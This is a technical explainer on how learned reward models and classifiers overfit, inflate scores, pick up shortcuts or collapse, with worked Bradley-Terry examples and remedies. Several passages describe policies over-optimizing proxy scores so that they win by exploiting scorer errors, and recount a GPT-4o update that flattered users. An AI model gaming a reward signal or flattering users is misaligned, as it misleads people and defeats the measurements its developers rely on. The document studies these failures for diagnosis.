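# Detecting overfitting and degenerate solutions in learned reward models and classifiers

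## How reward models and classifiers are trained, and four ways they fail

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score meant to represent how good the response is. Developers of language models train it on recorded judgements, usually choices that people or other models made between two responses. They then use the score in place of the judges, who are too slow and expensive to consult on every output. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer post-training process. Classifiers that mark solutions as correct or incorrect are built in much the same way and serve much the same purpose.

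A score can fail in several ways to reflect the quality it is meant to measure. Some of these failures show signs while developers are still training the network, and others appear only after another model has trained on the score. Telling them apart requires knowing how the score is produced.

### From a preference pair to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a response that an annotator chose, and a response that the annotator rejected. For example, if the prompt asks why the sky is blue, the annotator might choose a response explaining that air scatters short wavelengths of light more than long ones and reject one claiming that the sky reflects the sea.

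The network that scores the responses is typically a language model with a new final layer, called a linear head. It takes in the prompt and one response as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer before the head computes a vector of activations for every token. The hidden state $h$ is the last token's vector from the layer just before the head, and it is often a few thousand numbers long. The head is a learned vector $w$ of the same length, and the score is the dot product $s = w \cdot h$. The same network scores the other response separately.

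Training needs a quantity that is small when the chosen response scores higher. Most developers take it from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two scores:

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+e^{s_r}} = \sigma(s_c - s_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $s_r$ that of the rejected one, and their difference is the margin. The Bradley-Terry loss is minus the logarithm of this probability:

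$$L = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

If the response the annotator chose scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2, the margin is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. A network that gives every response the same score has exactly this loss, so it is a useful reference value when reading a training log.

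Substituting $s = w \cdot h$ turns the margin into $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, so the final layer does logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, on the difference between two hidden states. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this interpretation back to work from 1973 on predicting contests from the features of the players, and treats reward-model training as training a classifier with a cross-entropy loss. A correctness classifier, which Lambert calls an outcome reward model, instead applies $\sigma$ to the score of a single response, with "correct" or "incorrect" as the label. Both use the same sigmoid, logarithm and linear head, so they can fail in most of the same ways.

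Sun and colleagues also point out that typical preference datasets contain too few comparisons to estimate a separate strength for every response. Each response is usually compared with only one other, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses, whereas the estimate would take on the order of N log N random comparisons. Because a response's own comparisons don't determine its score, the network has to infer the score from features of the text that recur across pairs. Nothing in the loss restricts it to the features that the annotators cared about.

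### Why the level of a score means little

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the margin at 1 and the loss at 0.31. The same holds for any constant and any number of pairs. If the linear head includes a bias term, that term cancels out of every margin and gets no gradient from the loss. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt.

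A raw score of 4.1 thus carries no information on its own, and neither does the fact that one reward model gives higher scores than another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made reward models comparable by shifting each one's scores so that the starting model's outputs averaged zero. The scores of a classifier that rates single responses can't be shifted freely, because adding a constant changes the probability it reports.

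Multiplying both scores by a positive number does change the predicted probability, though not the ranking. If both scores in the example triple, the margin goes from 1 to 3 and the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.95. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true score can be used to pick out good responses. This is exactly true when choosing the best of several responses, but less true of reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

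### Fitting the scorer, then using it

Work with reward models has two stages. In the first, developers fit the model to preference pairs. According to Lambert, most reward models have no regularization beyond the loss itself, and the most common precaution against overfitting is to train for only one epoch (a single pass through the data). Even in one epoch, the model can see the same response several times. If an annotator ranks nine responses to one prompt, the ranking yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them.

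In the second stage developers freeze the scorer and use it on new outputs. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the weights of the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the task as

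$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\right] \le K$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ the model it started from. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved, and K caps the movement. Many implementations subtract a KL penalty from the score and set no hard cap. In either form the annotators have dropped out. Only the score counts, on responses that no annotator has judged.

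### Four failures of the scorer

Overfitting is improvement on the training data that does not carry over to new data from the same source. Suppose an annotator misclicks and marks the claim about the sea as the better answer. Because the rest of the data shows the opposite pattern, the network can lower its loss on that pair only by learning something peculiar to those two texts, which will be useless or harmful on other pairs. Training on new examples instead of repeating old ones avoids this problem. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one, the quality of the outputs they later selected with it did not change, while training for one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially. Repetition had no benefit in that experiment, but it can do harm when the network has more capacity or the labels are noisier.

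Score growth is a continuing rise in the size of scores or margins during training. It can come from larger weights in the head or from larger hidden states. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked both in models of one to three billion parameters. The length of the head vector stayed close to its initial value of one. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses, plotted for two 3-billion-parameter models, grew throughout a single epoch, and so did its spread. The loss favours this growth because widening the margin on a correctly ranked pair always lowers the loss a little further. The predicted probabilities then move toward certainty even if the model gets no better at ranking new pairs.

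A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure. Length is a familiar example. If annotators tended to choose thorough answers, and thorough answers ran longer, a network can do well by scoring length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that exploit surface cues which do predict the chosen response in their training distribution. A held-out set from the same source contains the same cues, so the shortcut also raises held-out accuracy, and the usual test for overfitting won't detect it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports reward models that favour the "style" of particular language models, or that are sensitive to the order of answers, and traces the simpler biases to spurious correlations.

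Degenerate solutions are trivial outputs that satisfy the training objective or at which training stalls. The simplest for a reward model is to give every response the same score, which keeps the loss at ln 2. A classifier may give every input the same label. If 95% of the solutions in the training set are correct, answering "correct" every time gives 95% accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that, with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size they tried had a loss barely better than chance. Constant scores would give a loss close to this, but so would weak, noisy scores that are right slightly more often than wrong, so one has to check the spread of the scores to tell which it is.

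### Over-optimization is not overfitting

Unlike these faults in the scorer itself, over-optimization comes from how the scorer is used. It happens when someone optimizes outputs against the learned score so far that the score rises while true quality falls. To study this, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human annotators and took its score, the gold score, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to produce a proxy score, then raised that proxy score by training a policy or by best-of-n selection. As optimization went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, along curves regular enough for them to fit scaling laws.

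The literature uses "over-optimization" inconsistently. Hong and colleagues apply it to a scorer whose accuracy improves on familiar prompts and response sources but stalls or drops on unfamiliar ones, before any policy has trained on its scores. This failure to generalize is close to overfitting as defined above.

Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization in *Over Optimization*, an online chapter of his book. In overfitting, training accuracy diverges from held-out accuracy, though both measure the same task. In over-optimization, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score no longer reflects how well it meets the goal. In a lecture titled *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, he adds that the proxy can improve on validation data as well, and concludes that the problem is measurement rather than generalization.

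Over-optimization is distinct from overfitting, but the two are related because the scorer's errors come partly from learning on a limited sample. Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better gold scores and less over-optimization, and the theory of Aouad and colleagues ties the achievable gain to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More data of the same kind would not help if generalization played no part. An overfitted scorer is easier to exploit, but for diagnosis it matters more that a scorer can be exploited without being overfitted.

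A flaw that barely changes test accuracy can have a large effect under optimization, which searches for the highest-scoring responses, where the scorer's upward errors collect. Suppose one response in a thousand contains an odd phrase that the scorer wildly overrates. A held-out test of 1,000 pairs has 2,000 responses, about two of which contain the phrase, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. But if the scorer is used for best-of-n sampling, the phrase appears among the candidates and wins about 1.6% of the time with n = 16, and about 63% of the time with n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go further because it makes the winning phrase more common in the next batch.

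Test accuracy can also mislead when the test responses come from models other than the policy being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks as the true reward does, gives this warning about benchmarks because the reward model scores only the policy's own outputs during training. The evidence supports the warning more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its test set strongly predicts results in best-of-n sampling, but that results in reinforcement learning also depend on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studied only reinforcement learning and found that accuracy on the same benchmark correlated negatively with how much the policy improved. Accuracy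 on the prompts used to train the policy predicted improvement much better.

Lambert's lecture gives an example from outside the laboratory, an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything. Part of the training signal came from a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trial comparisons preferred the new version. Only some expert testers had said that it felt off. This is not a textbook example, because there was no gold score to show a decline and the users' preference in the trials was itself one of the misleading measurements.

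### What shows during fitting, and what shows only later

Overfitting, score growth and constant scores can all be detected while the scorer is training by holding out some pairs and logging the size and spread of the scores along with the loss. Shortcuts are also present at that stage, but ordinary held-out pairs don't reveal them. Finding them requires pairs in which the cue favors the worse answer, such as a short correct answer paired with a long wrong one. Without such pairs, shortcuts may go unnoticed until the second stage, when the policy's answers start getting longer.

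Over-optimization cannot appear before the second stage, because it concerns outputs that do not exist until someone optimizes for them. Measurements on the scorer alone give at most a hint of how much to expect. Gao and colleagues tested whether reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and described their evidence that they do as weak. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the standard check as comparing average proxy and gold scores on held-out prompts, but objects that averages hide disagreement among the highest-scoring outputs, which influence the policy most. The check also requires a gold score, which is usually unavailable outside experiments.

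## Why scores keep growing after the training data are fitted

The Bradley-Terry loss stays above zero at any finite margin, even when a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly. The scores can therefore keep growing for as long as training lasts.

### One weight and one pair

Take the smallest possible reward model, with a single weight $w$ and a single preference pair whose hidden states differ by 1. The margin is then $w$ itself and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, whose slope is negative at every finite $w$. Gradient descent with very small steps follows

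$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{w}}$$

and integrating from $w = 0$ gives

$$w + e^{w} = t + 1$$

The exponential soon becomes much larger than the other term on the left, so $w$ stays close to $\log t$. It is about 2.2 at $t = 10$, 4.6 at $t = 100$ and 6.9 at $t = 1000$, while the loss falls from 0.11 to 0.010 to 0.0010. Every tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The margin is a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, but on an ordinary plot it seems to level off, which is easy to mistake for convergence.

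When labels conflict, the loss is lowest at a finite margin. Suppose four annotators judge the pair and one of them prefers the other response. Widening the margin $w$ lowers the loss on three judgements and raises it on the fourth, and these effects balance where $\sigma(w) = 3/4$, at $w = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. Some growth is therefore necessary, because scores usually start near zero and the margins have to widen until they match how often annotators agree.

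### The length grows while the direction settles

With many weights, scores keep growing when the data are linearly separable, meaning that some direction $w_*$ gives every training pair a positive margin. Doubling $w_*$ then doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that no finite minimum exists. The gradient would be zero at a minimum, but at every finite $w$ its dot product with $w_*$ is a sum of strictly negative terms, one per example.

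Their main theorem describes where the weights go instead:

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin separator, the shortest vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the length of $w$ grows like $\log t$ and its direction tends to that of $\hat{w}$. This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin. As the margins grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, which therefore determine the final direction.

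Only the direction of $w$ determines which of two responses scores higher, so growth in its length alone need not change any ranking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes late training as growth in length combined with a slow rotation. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the error in direction falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, such as from a thousand to a million. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds the same limit and rate for large constant step sizes.

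This rotation can reduce errors on new data. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs without regularization. Between epoch 50 and the end, the length of the last weight layer grew from 13.6 to 27.5, and classification error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the validation loss rose. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects such gains to standard bounds on the error of large-margin predictors. However, preference data are noisier than photographs, and if the pairs with the smallest margins are the mislabelled ones, late training rotates the weights to fit the wrong labels.

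The theorem covers linear models trained by plain gradient descent, and reward models are neither linear nor usually trained that way. Soudry and colleagues tried Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's updates, on a small dataset, and it had still not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs. The loss has no finite minimum with any optimizer, because that depends on the loss and the data. The same is true for deep networks, because once a network without a bias in its final layer ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up that layer lowers the loss without changing any ranking.

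### When real data are separable

Statisticians have long known this problem as the failure of maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable and is equivalent to minimizing the logistic loss. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) credits Albert and Anderson (1984) with the result that the maximum likelihood estimate is finite if and only if the data are not separated.

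A few examples in many dimensions are easy to separate. A linear probe, for example, is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen activations. With 500 labelled examples and 4,096 activations per example, there are more unknowns than equations, so unless the examples are linearly dependent, the probe can reach 100% training accuracy on any labels, including random ones. Once it does, the size of its weights mostly reflects when training stopped.

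Classes can be separable even when there are more examples than dimensions. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) proved that, for Gaussian features and large samples, whether the estimate exists depends on a sharp threshold in the number of features per example. Above the threshold, the estimate almost surely does not exist. When the features carry no signal about the labels, the threshold is one feature for every two examples. It drops as the signal gets stronger, because a stronger signal makes the classes easier to separate. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of feature distributions and of models for yes-or-no outcomes.

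A reward model that trains all its layers is even less constrained because training can also change the hidden states. If the model is large enough, it can memorize even a pair that an annotator mislabeled by a misclick, and rank the two responses as labeled. The only examples it cannot fit are identical texts with opposite labels, which are rare in datasets where each pair is judged once.

In a single epoch, every update uses pairs the model has not yet trained on, so training roughly follows the loss on fresh data. Where annotators disagree unpredictably, that loss is lowest at a finite score gap. Repeated passes lower the loss on the training sample, which may keep falling as the gap grows. The growth that Hong, Lee and colleagues measured within one epoch could therefore be partly legitimate.

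### One comparison against a hundred

Divergence can do harm even if it leaves the rankings unchanged. This can happen when the evidence is uneven, because some scores then diverge and others do not. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) isolates this effect with a multi-armed bandit, a standard simplification with a few options, or arms, and no text. The reward model is a table with one score per arm, so nothing learned about one arm carries over to another through shared features.

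In one example, arm 1 has a true reward of 1 and arms 2 and 3 have 0. The data compare arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times but with arm 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, arm 3 wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood puts its score infinitely far above arm 1's, and a policy that maximizes the learned score chooses arm 3 and gets a reward of 0. A theorem generalizes this example. For any sample size above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully fitted scores have an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons. The 0.09 is the product of the chance that the rare comparison occurs exactly once (at least 0.36) and the chance that the worse arm wins it (about 0.26). If the distribution of comparisons is fixed, the estimates do converge to the true rewards as the amount of data goes to infinity.

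Suppose response A beats C in 60 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in their only comparison. Maximum likelihood estimation gives A a score $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41, above C's. It gives B a score infinitely far above C's, so a single comparison is enough to rank B first.

If training instead stops after one gradient step, A ranks first because the scores are proportional to net wins. All scores start at zero, so every comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, say 0.01. A has 60 wins and 40 losses, a net of +20, and moves to 0.20. B has a net of +1 and moves to 0.01. C has 40 wins and 61 losses and moves to −0.21. If training continues with steps of the same size, A's lead over C stays near 0.41 while B's score keeps rising, and B overtakes A after about 15 more steps.

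Zhu and colleagues offer the net-wins result as an explanation of why one or two epochs work well for reward models. The explanation is suggestive, but an epoch contains many gradient steps, and net wins are a crude criterion. A response that won 9 of 10 comparisons would have net wins of +8 and rank below A, although its win rate is much higher.

### Training the labels along with the model

Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, keeps the protection of early stopping while allowing training to go on. Each comparison starts with a hard label of 1 or 0. In every epoch the algorithm first updates the model on the current labels with step size $\alpha$. It then moves each label part of the way toward the model's own prediction:

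$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma(s - s')$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the scores of the two responses and $y$ is the label for the first one winning.

At the end of the first step in the example, the model gives B a 55% chance of beating C. With $\beta = 0.7$, B's label therefore drops from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.69. Each update to a score is proportional to the gap between label and prediction. For B, that gap was 0.5 at the start, is now 0.13, and will be about 0.04 one round later, so B's score stalls at about 0.01. Between A and C, the 60 labels of 1 fall to 0.72 and the 40 labels of 0 rise to 0.42. Their average is still 0.60, which the model already predicts, so A keeps its lead. The method works because the scores for a pair with many comparisons reach the right values before the labels have changed much, while the labels for a pair with few comparisons move toward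 the model's predictions first.

The analysis by Zhu and colleagues labels comparisons differently from the algorithm they print. The analysis uses a single label for each pair of arms and flips it for comparisons that went the other way. The scores then settle only when they are all equal, so training must stop before they get there. The printed algorithm uses a separate label for each comparison. Predictions and average labels move toward each other until they meet, and the scores stay at the values they have reached by then. In either case, the result depends on the ratio of the two step sizes.

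Zhu and colleagues first tested iterative smoothing on bandits with 10 and 20 arms, using only 60 comparisons and one random seed. Loss on new comparisons rose during training for maximum likelihood and for a pessimistic variant that subtracts a margin of uncertainty from the scores of rarely compared arms. With iterative smoothing, the loss fell until it levelled off, and a policy optimized hard against the scores found the best arm.

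The language-model test used prompts and responses from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A 6-billion-parameter reward model, treated as the true reward, relabelled the pairs, and reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss under smoothing kept falling. A 125-million-parameter policy was then trained against each reward model. With ordinary reward models, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, but with smoothed ones it kept rising. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training barely lowered test accuracy, yet the policies still ended up with clearly different true rewards.

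These results support the method only against plain maximum likelihood. Neither experiment includes weight decay or fixed label smoothing, so it's unclear how much the adaptive labels add. The procedure also restored the best checkpoint after each epoch, which is a form of early stopping. And because the labels came from a Bradley-Terry model, the noise was exactly the kind the theory assumes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they address variance in the preference data and that bias may also contribute. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, the labels agree with each other, so smoothing doesn't remove the preference.

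### When the arithmetic runs out

Finite precision can stop learning when exact arithmetic would let it continue. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than $2^{-23}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. The softmax loss, the many-class version of the logistic loss, sums one exponential per class. Once the correct class's score leads the others by about 16, adding the smaller exponentials no longer changes the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient through the correct class. The same calculation gives a limit of about 7 in the standard 16-bit format and about 36 in 64-bit arithmetic.

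Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this Softmax Collapse and studied it in small networks that learn addition modulo 113 and similar tasks. Such networks often grok, meaning that they memorize the training examples and only much later start to get new ones right. After training accuracy reached 100%, the gradient lined up with the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Steps in that direction enlarge the outputs without changing any prediction. Without weight decay, the networks stopped improving on test examples when the collapse began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic.

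Two interventions support the causal claim. The first replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly. The networks then generalized without weight decay even though their weights grew substantially, so large weights had not blocked learning. The second removed the part of each gradient that points along the weights. A network trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations without first overfitting.

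How far this applies to reward models is unclear. A Bradley-Terry loss computed literally from its formula would hit the same limit at a margin of about 16. Standard software computes the log-sigmoid in a way that avoids the rounding, so the gradient shrinks smoothly. At that margin, though, the gradient is only about one ten-millionth, and the pair contributes almost nothing to training. The one-weight model would need $t$ of about 9 million to reach that margin. Deep networks can reach it faster, because scaling up several layers at once multiplies their effects. A difference that may matter more is that continued training can find an exact rule for modular addition, whereas much of what remains in preference data after the pairs are fitted is noise.

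### What each remedy bounds

The usual remedies all keep scores finite, but they limit different quantities. The table shows the effect of each on the one-weight model and on the example with A, B and C.

| Remedy | What it bounds | Margin in the one-weight model | First place among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Unlimited | B |
| Weight decay, strength 0.01 | Length of the weights | 3.4 | A only if the decay is strong |
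| Label smoothing, 10% | Margin of each pair | 2.2 | B |
| Early stopping at t = 10 | Amount of training | 2.2 | A if training stops soon enough |
| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | Margin and stated confidence | 2.4 | B |
| Iterative data smoothing | Remaining pull of each label | Depends on the two step sizes | A if labels move fast enough |

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero at each step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding $\lambda w^2/2$ to the loss, and the one weight settles where $\lambda w = 1/(1+e^w)$. Reducing $\lambda$ tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, only raises that value from 3.4 to 5.2. Decay affects margins through the weights, so it matters which weights it covers. Decaying the head alone would do little in the models that Hong, Lee and colleagues measured, because the growth was in the hidden states. Finite scores also don't guarantee a sensible ranking.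 If the penalty applies directly to the three scores and the loss is summed over comparisons, a penalty strength of 1 still leaves B ahead of A, at 0.33 against 0.04. A strength of 10 puts A ahead of B, at 0.15 against 0.04.

Label smoothing replaces the hard label 1 with a fixed $1-\varepsilon$. The optimal margin for a pair that always has the same winner is then $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the gradient shrinks any larger margin. But label smoothing treats every comparison the same, regardless of how many others support it. In the example, B still leads C by 2.2, while A leads C by only 0.32.

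The KL-regularized objective comes from Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their model reads some example preferences before judging a pair and has two outputs per response. One is a utility, and the difference in utilities gives a preference probability $\mu$ in the usual way. The other feeds a concentration $\tau$ that expresses how sure the model is of $\mu$. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, and the loss adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for its KL divergence from a fixed prior. With a uniform prior, the loss for a single pair has exactly one minimum:

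$$\mu^* = \frac{1+1/\lambda}{2+1/\lambda}, \qquad \tau^* = 2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The best margin is therefore $\log(1+1/\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this is about 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92. A Bayesian who started from one imaginary win for each side would reach the same probability after seeing the chosen response win ten times. The paper's main version divides $\lambda$ by the number of example preferences, so with 16 examples the best margin rises to about 5.1.

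If the two outputs can take any value, this optimum gives the same margins as fixed label smoothing with $\varepsilon = \lambda/(1+2\lambda)$, and B still comes first. Under label smoothing, the pull back toward the optimum never exceeds $\varepsilon$, but Hong, Tang and Wang show that with their penalty, at a fixed concentration, it grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches 1.

They describe the result as a theoretical guarantee against over-optimization, which is too strong. The result concerns the best outputs for each training pair separately, whereas a network has to score all pairs with the same weights. A capped margin on training pairs is also little evidence about the responses that a policy will later produce. Their experiments are inconclusive too. A policy trained on their scores solved 53.8% of a set of mathematics problems, against 51.4% with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but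 the two scorers had different base models and sizes. With a stronger penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$, the figure was 50.2%.

The theorem also does not cover the score used in that experiment. The score multiplies the utility by a function of the confidence output, but the training loss determines only differences in utility. Adding a constant to every utility would leave the loss unchanged but could reorder the responses, because the constant would change the score more where confidence is high.

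## Reading loss, accuracy and calibration on held-out data

Developers set some preference pairs aside before training and track loss, accuracy and calibration on both these and the training pairs. This lets them check whether the model has learned anything that holds for pairs it wasn't trained on, which they can't determine from a cap on the training pairs' scores.

### Five curves and a worked example

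Training loss falls almost regardless of what the model is learning, so a falling curve mainly shows that the optimizer works. Held-out loss is the same loss averaged over pairs excluded from training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, however small. The mean margin and the range of scores show how large the model's outputs have become, and calibration error measures how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

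Confidence needs a careful definition here. The predicted probability of the chosen response won't do, because the chosen response wins every recorded comparison by definition. The usual measure is the probability that the model gives to whichever response it scores higher, $\sigma(|s_c - s_r|)$, which is never below one half. The prediction counts as correct if the annotator chose that response too. In a calibrated model, 80% of the predictions with 80% confidence are correct. Few pairs share exactly the same confidence, so Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort predictions into M bins of equal width and compute the expected calibration error:

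$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within a bin.

Suppose a reward model ranks 75 of 100 held-out pairs correctly and every margin has size 1. A correct pair has a loss of 0.313 and a wrong one 1.313, so the mean is 0.563. Multiplying every score by 4 changes these losses to 0.018 and 4.018, and the mean to 1.018. Dividing the original scores by 4 also raises the loss, because the predicted probabilities are then too close to 0.5.

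| Scores multiplied by | Accuracy | Mean margin | Confidence | Mean loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.56 | 0.638 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.563 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 75% | 2 | 0.98 | 1.018 | 0.23 |

With the scores multiplied by 4, the loss is well above 0.693, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score, even though the model still ranks three in four pairs correctly. Almost 99% of the loss comes from the 25 wrong pairs. The mean margin has also quadrupled, so someone watching only that curve might think the model had improved.

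A rise in held-out loss can therefore mean that the ranking is getting worse or only that the scores have grown. One can distinguish these cases by multiplying all the scores by the positive number that minimizes the loss on one part of the held-out data, then computing the loss on the rest. In the example, this brings every row of the table to 0.562. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses such a factor, fitted by cross-validation, to compare two theories of how people choose. Their losses were 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.69 for an uninformed guess. If the rescaled loss also rises during training, an overall increase in the size of the scores does not fully explain the problem.

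Calibration error can also be misleading. A model that gives every response the same score has 50% confidence in each comparison and, if ties are broken by coin toss, 50% accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) notes that calibration error depends on the number of bins and the position of their edges. With ten bins between 0 and 1, comparisons of two responses fill only the upper five. Small samples also make the error imprecise. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the 0.02 in the table would be indistinguishable from zero.

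### Log loss overfits first

Guo and colleagues found the pattern from the worked example in real classifiers. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and cut the learning rate at epoch 250. Test loss and test error both dropped immediately. The loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Soudry and colleagues saw the same divergence on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the network growing still more confident after it has fitted the training images, so that each mistake on new images adds more to the loss.

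They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in those with less weight decay, though they did not claim to have shown causation. Calibration kept improving as they added weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, is the rescaling described above, which divides the network's outputs by one number fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other studies have confirmed some of the 2017 findings. It also uses temperature scaling in its analysis, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration. A theoretical study, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), compares classifiers whose regularization was tuned for the lowest validation loss with those tuned for the lowest classification error.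 After temperature scaling, the two had very similar calibration, and tuning for classification error gave the lowest test error.

For reward models, this suggests picking the checkpoint by held-out accuracy and correcting the scale afterwards. The scale matters in reinforcement learning, and so do the relative sizes of the margins. Accuracy doesn't measure those relative sizes, so the loss after rescaling is worth checking too.

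*InfAlign* (2024) uses "miscalibrated" in a different sense. It plots the scores of 100 responses to each of ten prompts against their ranks, and calls a reward model trained on helpfulness data miscalibrated because the points for most prompts lie far from a straight line. This comparison involves no human judgements, and a model whose stated probabilities were exactly right could fail it.

### One epoch or several

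Early reward models were trained on the same data many times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained theirs on people's choices between one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. For Atari, they kept the latest 3,000 labels and looped over them continuously. To control overfitting, they held out 1/e of the data (about 37%) for each predictor and adjusted the weight penalty to keep validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times training loss. According to an appendix to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), this penalty grows by 0.1% at each learning step if validation loss is more than 50% above training loss, and shrinks at the same rate if validation loss is less than 10% above.

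The lower limit is unusual because it treats too small a gap as a sign that the penalty is too strong. The upper limit works poorly on noisy data. If training loss is 0.6, as it might be where annotators often disagree, the rule doesn't increase the penalty until validation loss passes 0.9, even though constant scores would give a loss of 0.69. For any training loss above 0.46, the range between the limits includes models whose validation loss is worse than chance.

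Both projects also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps predicted probabilities between 5% and 95%. A mislabelled pair then has a loss of at most 3.0, however large its margin.

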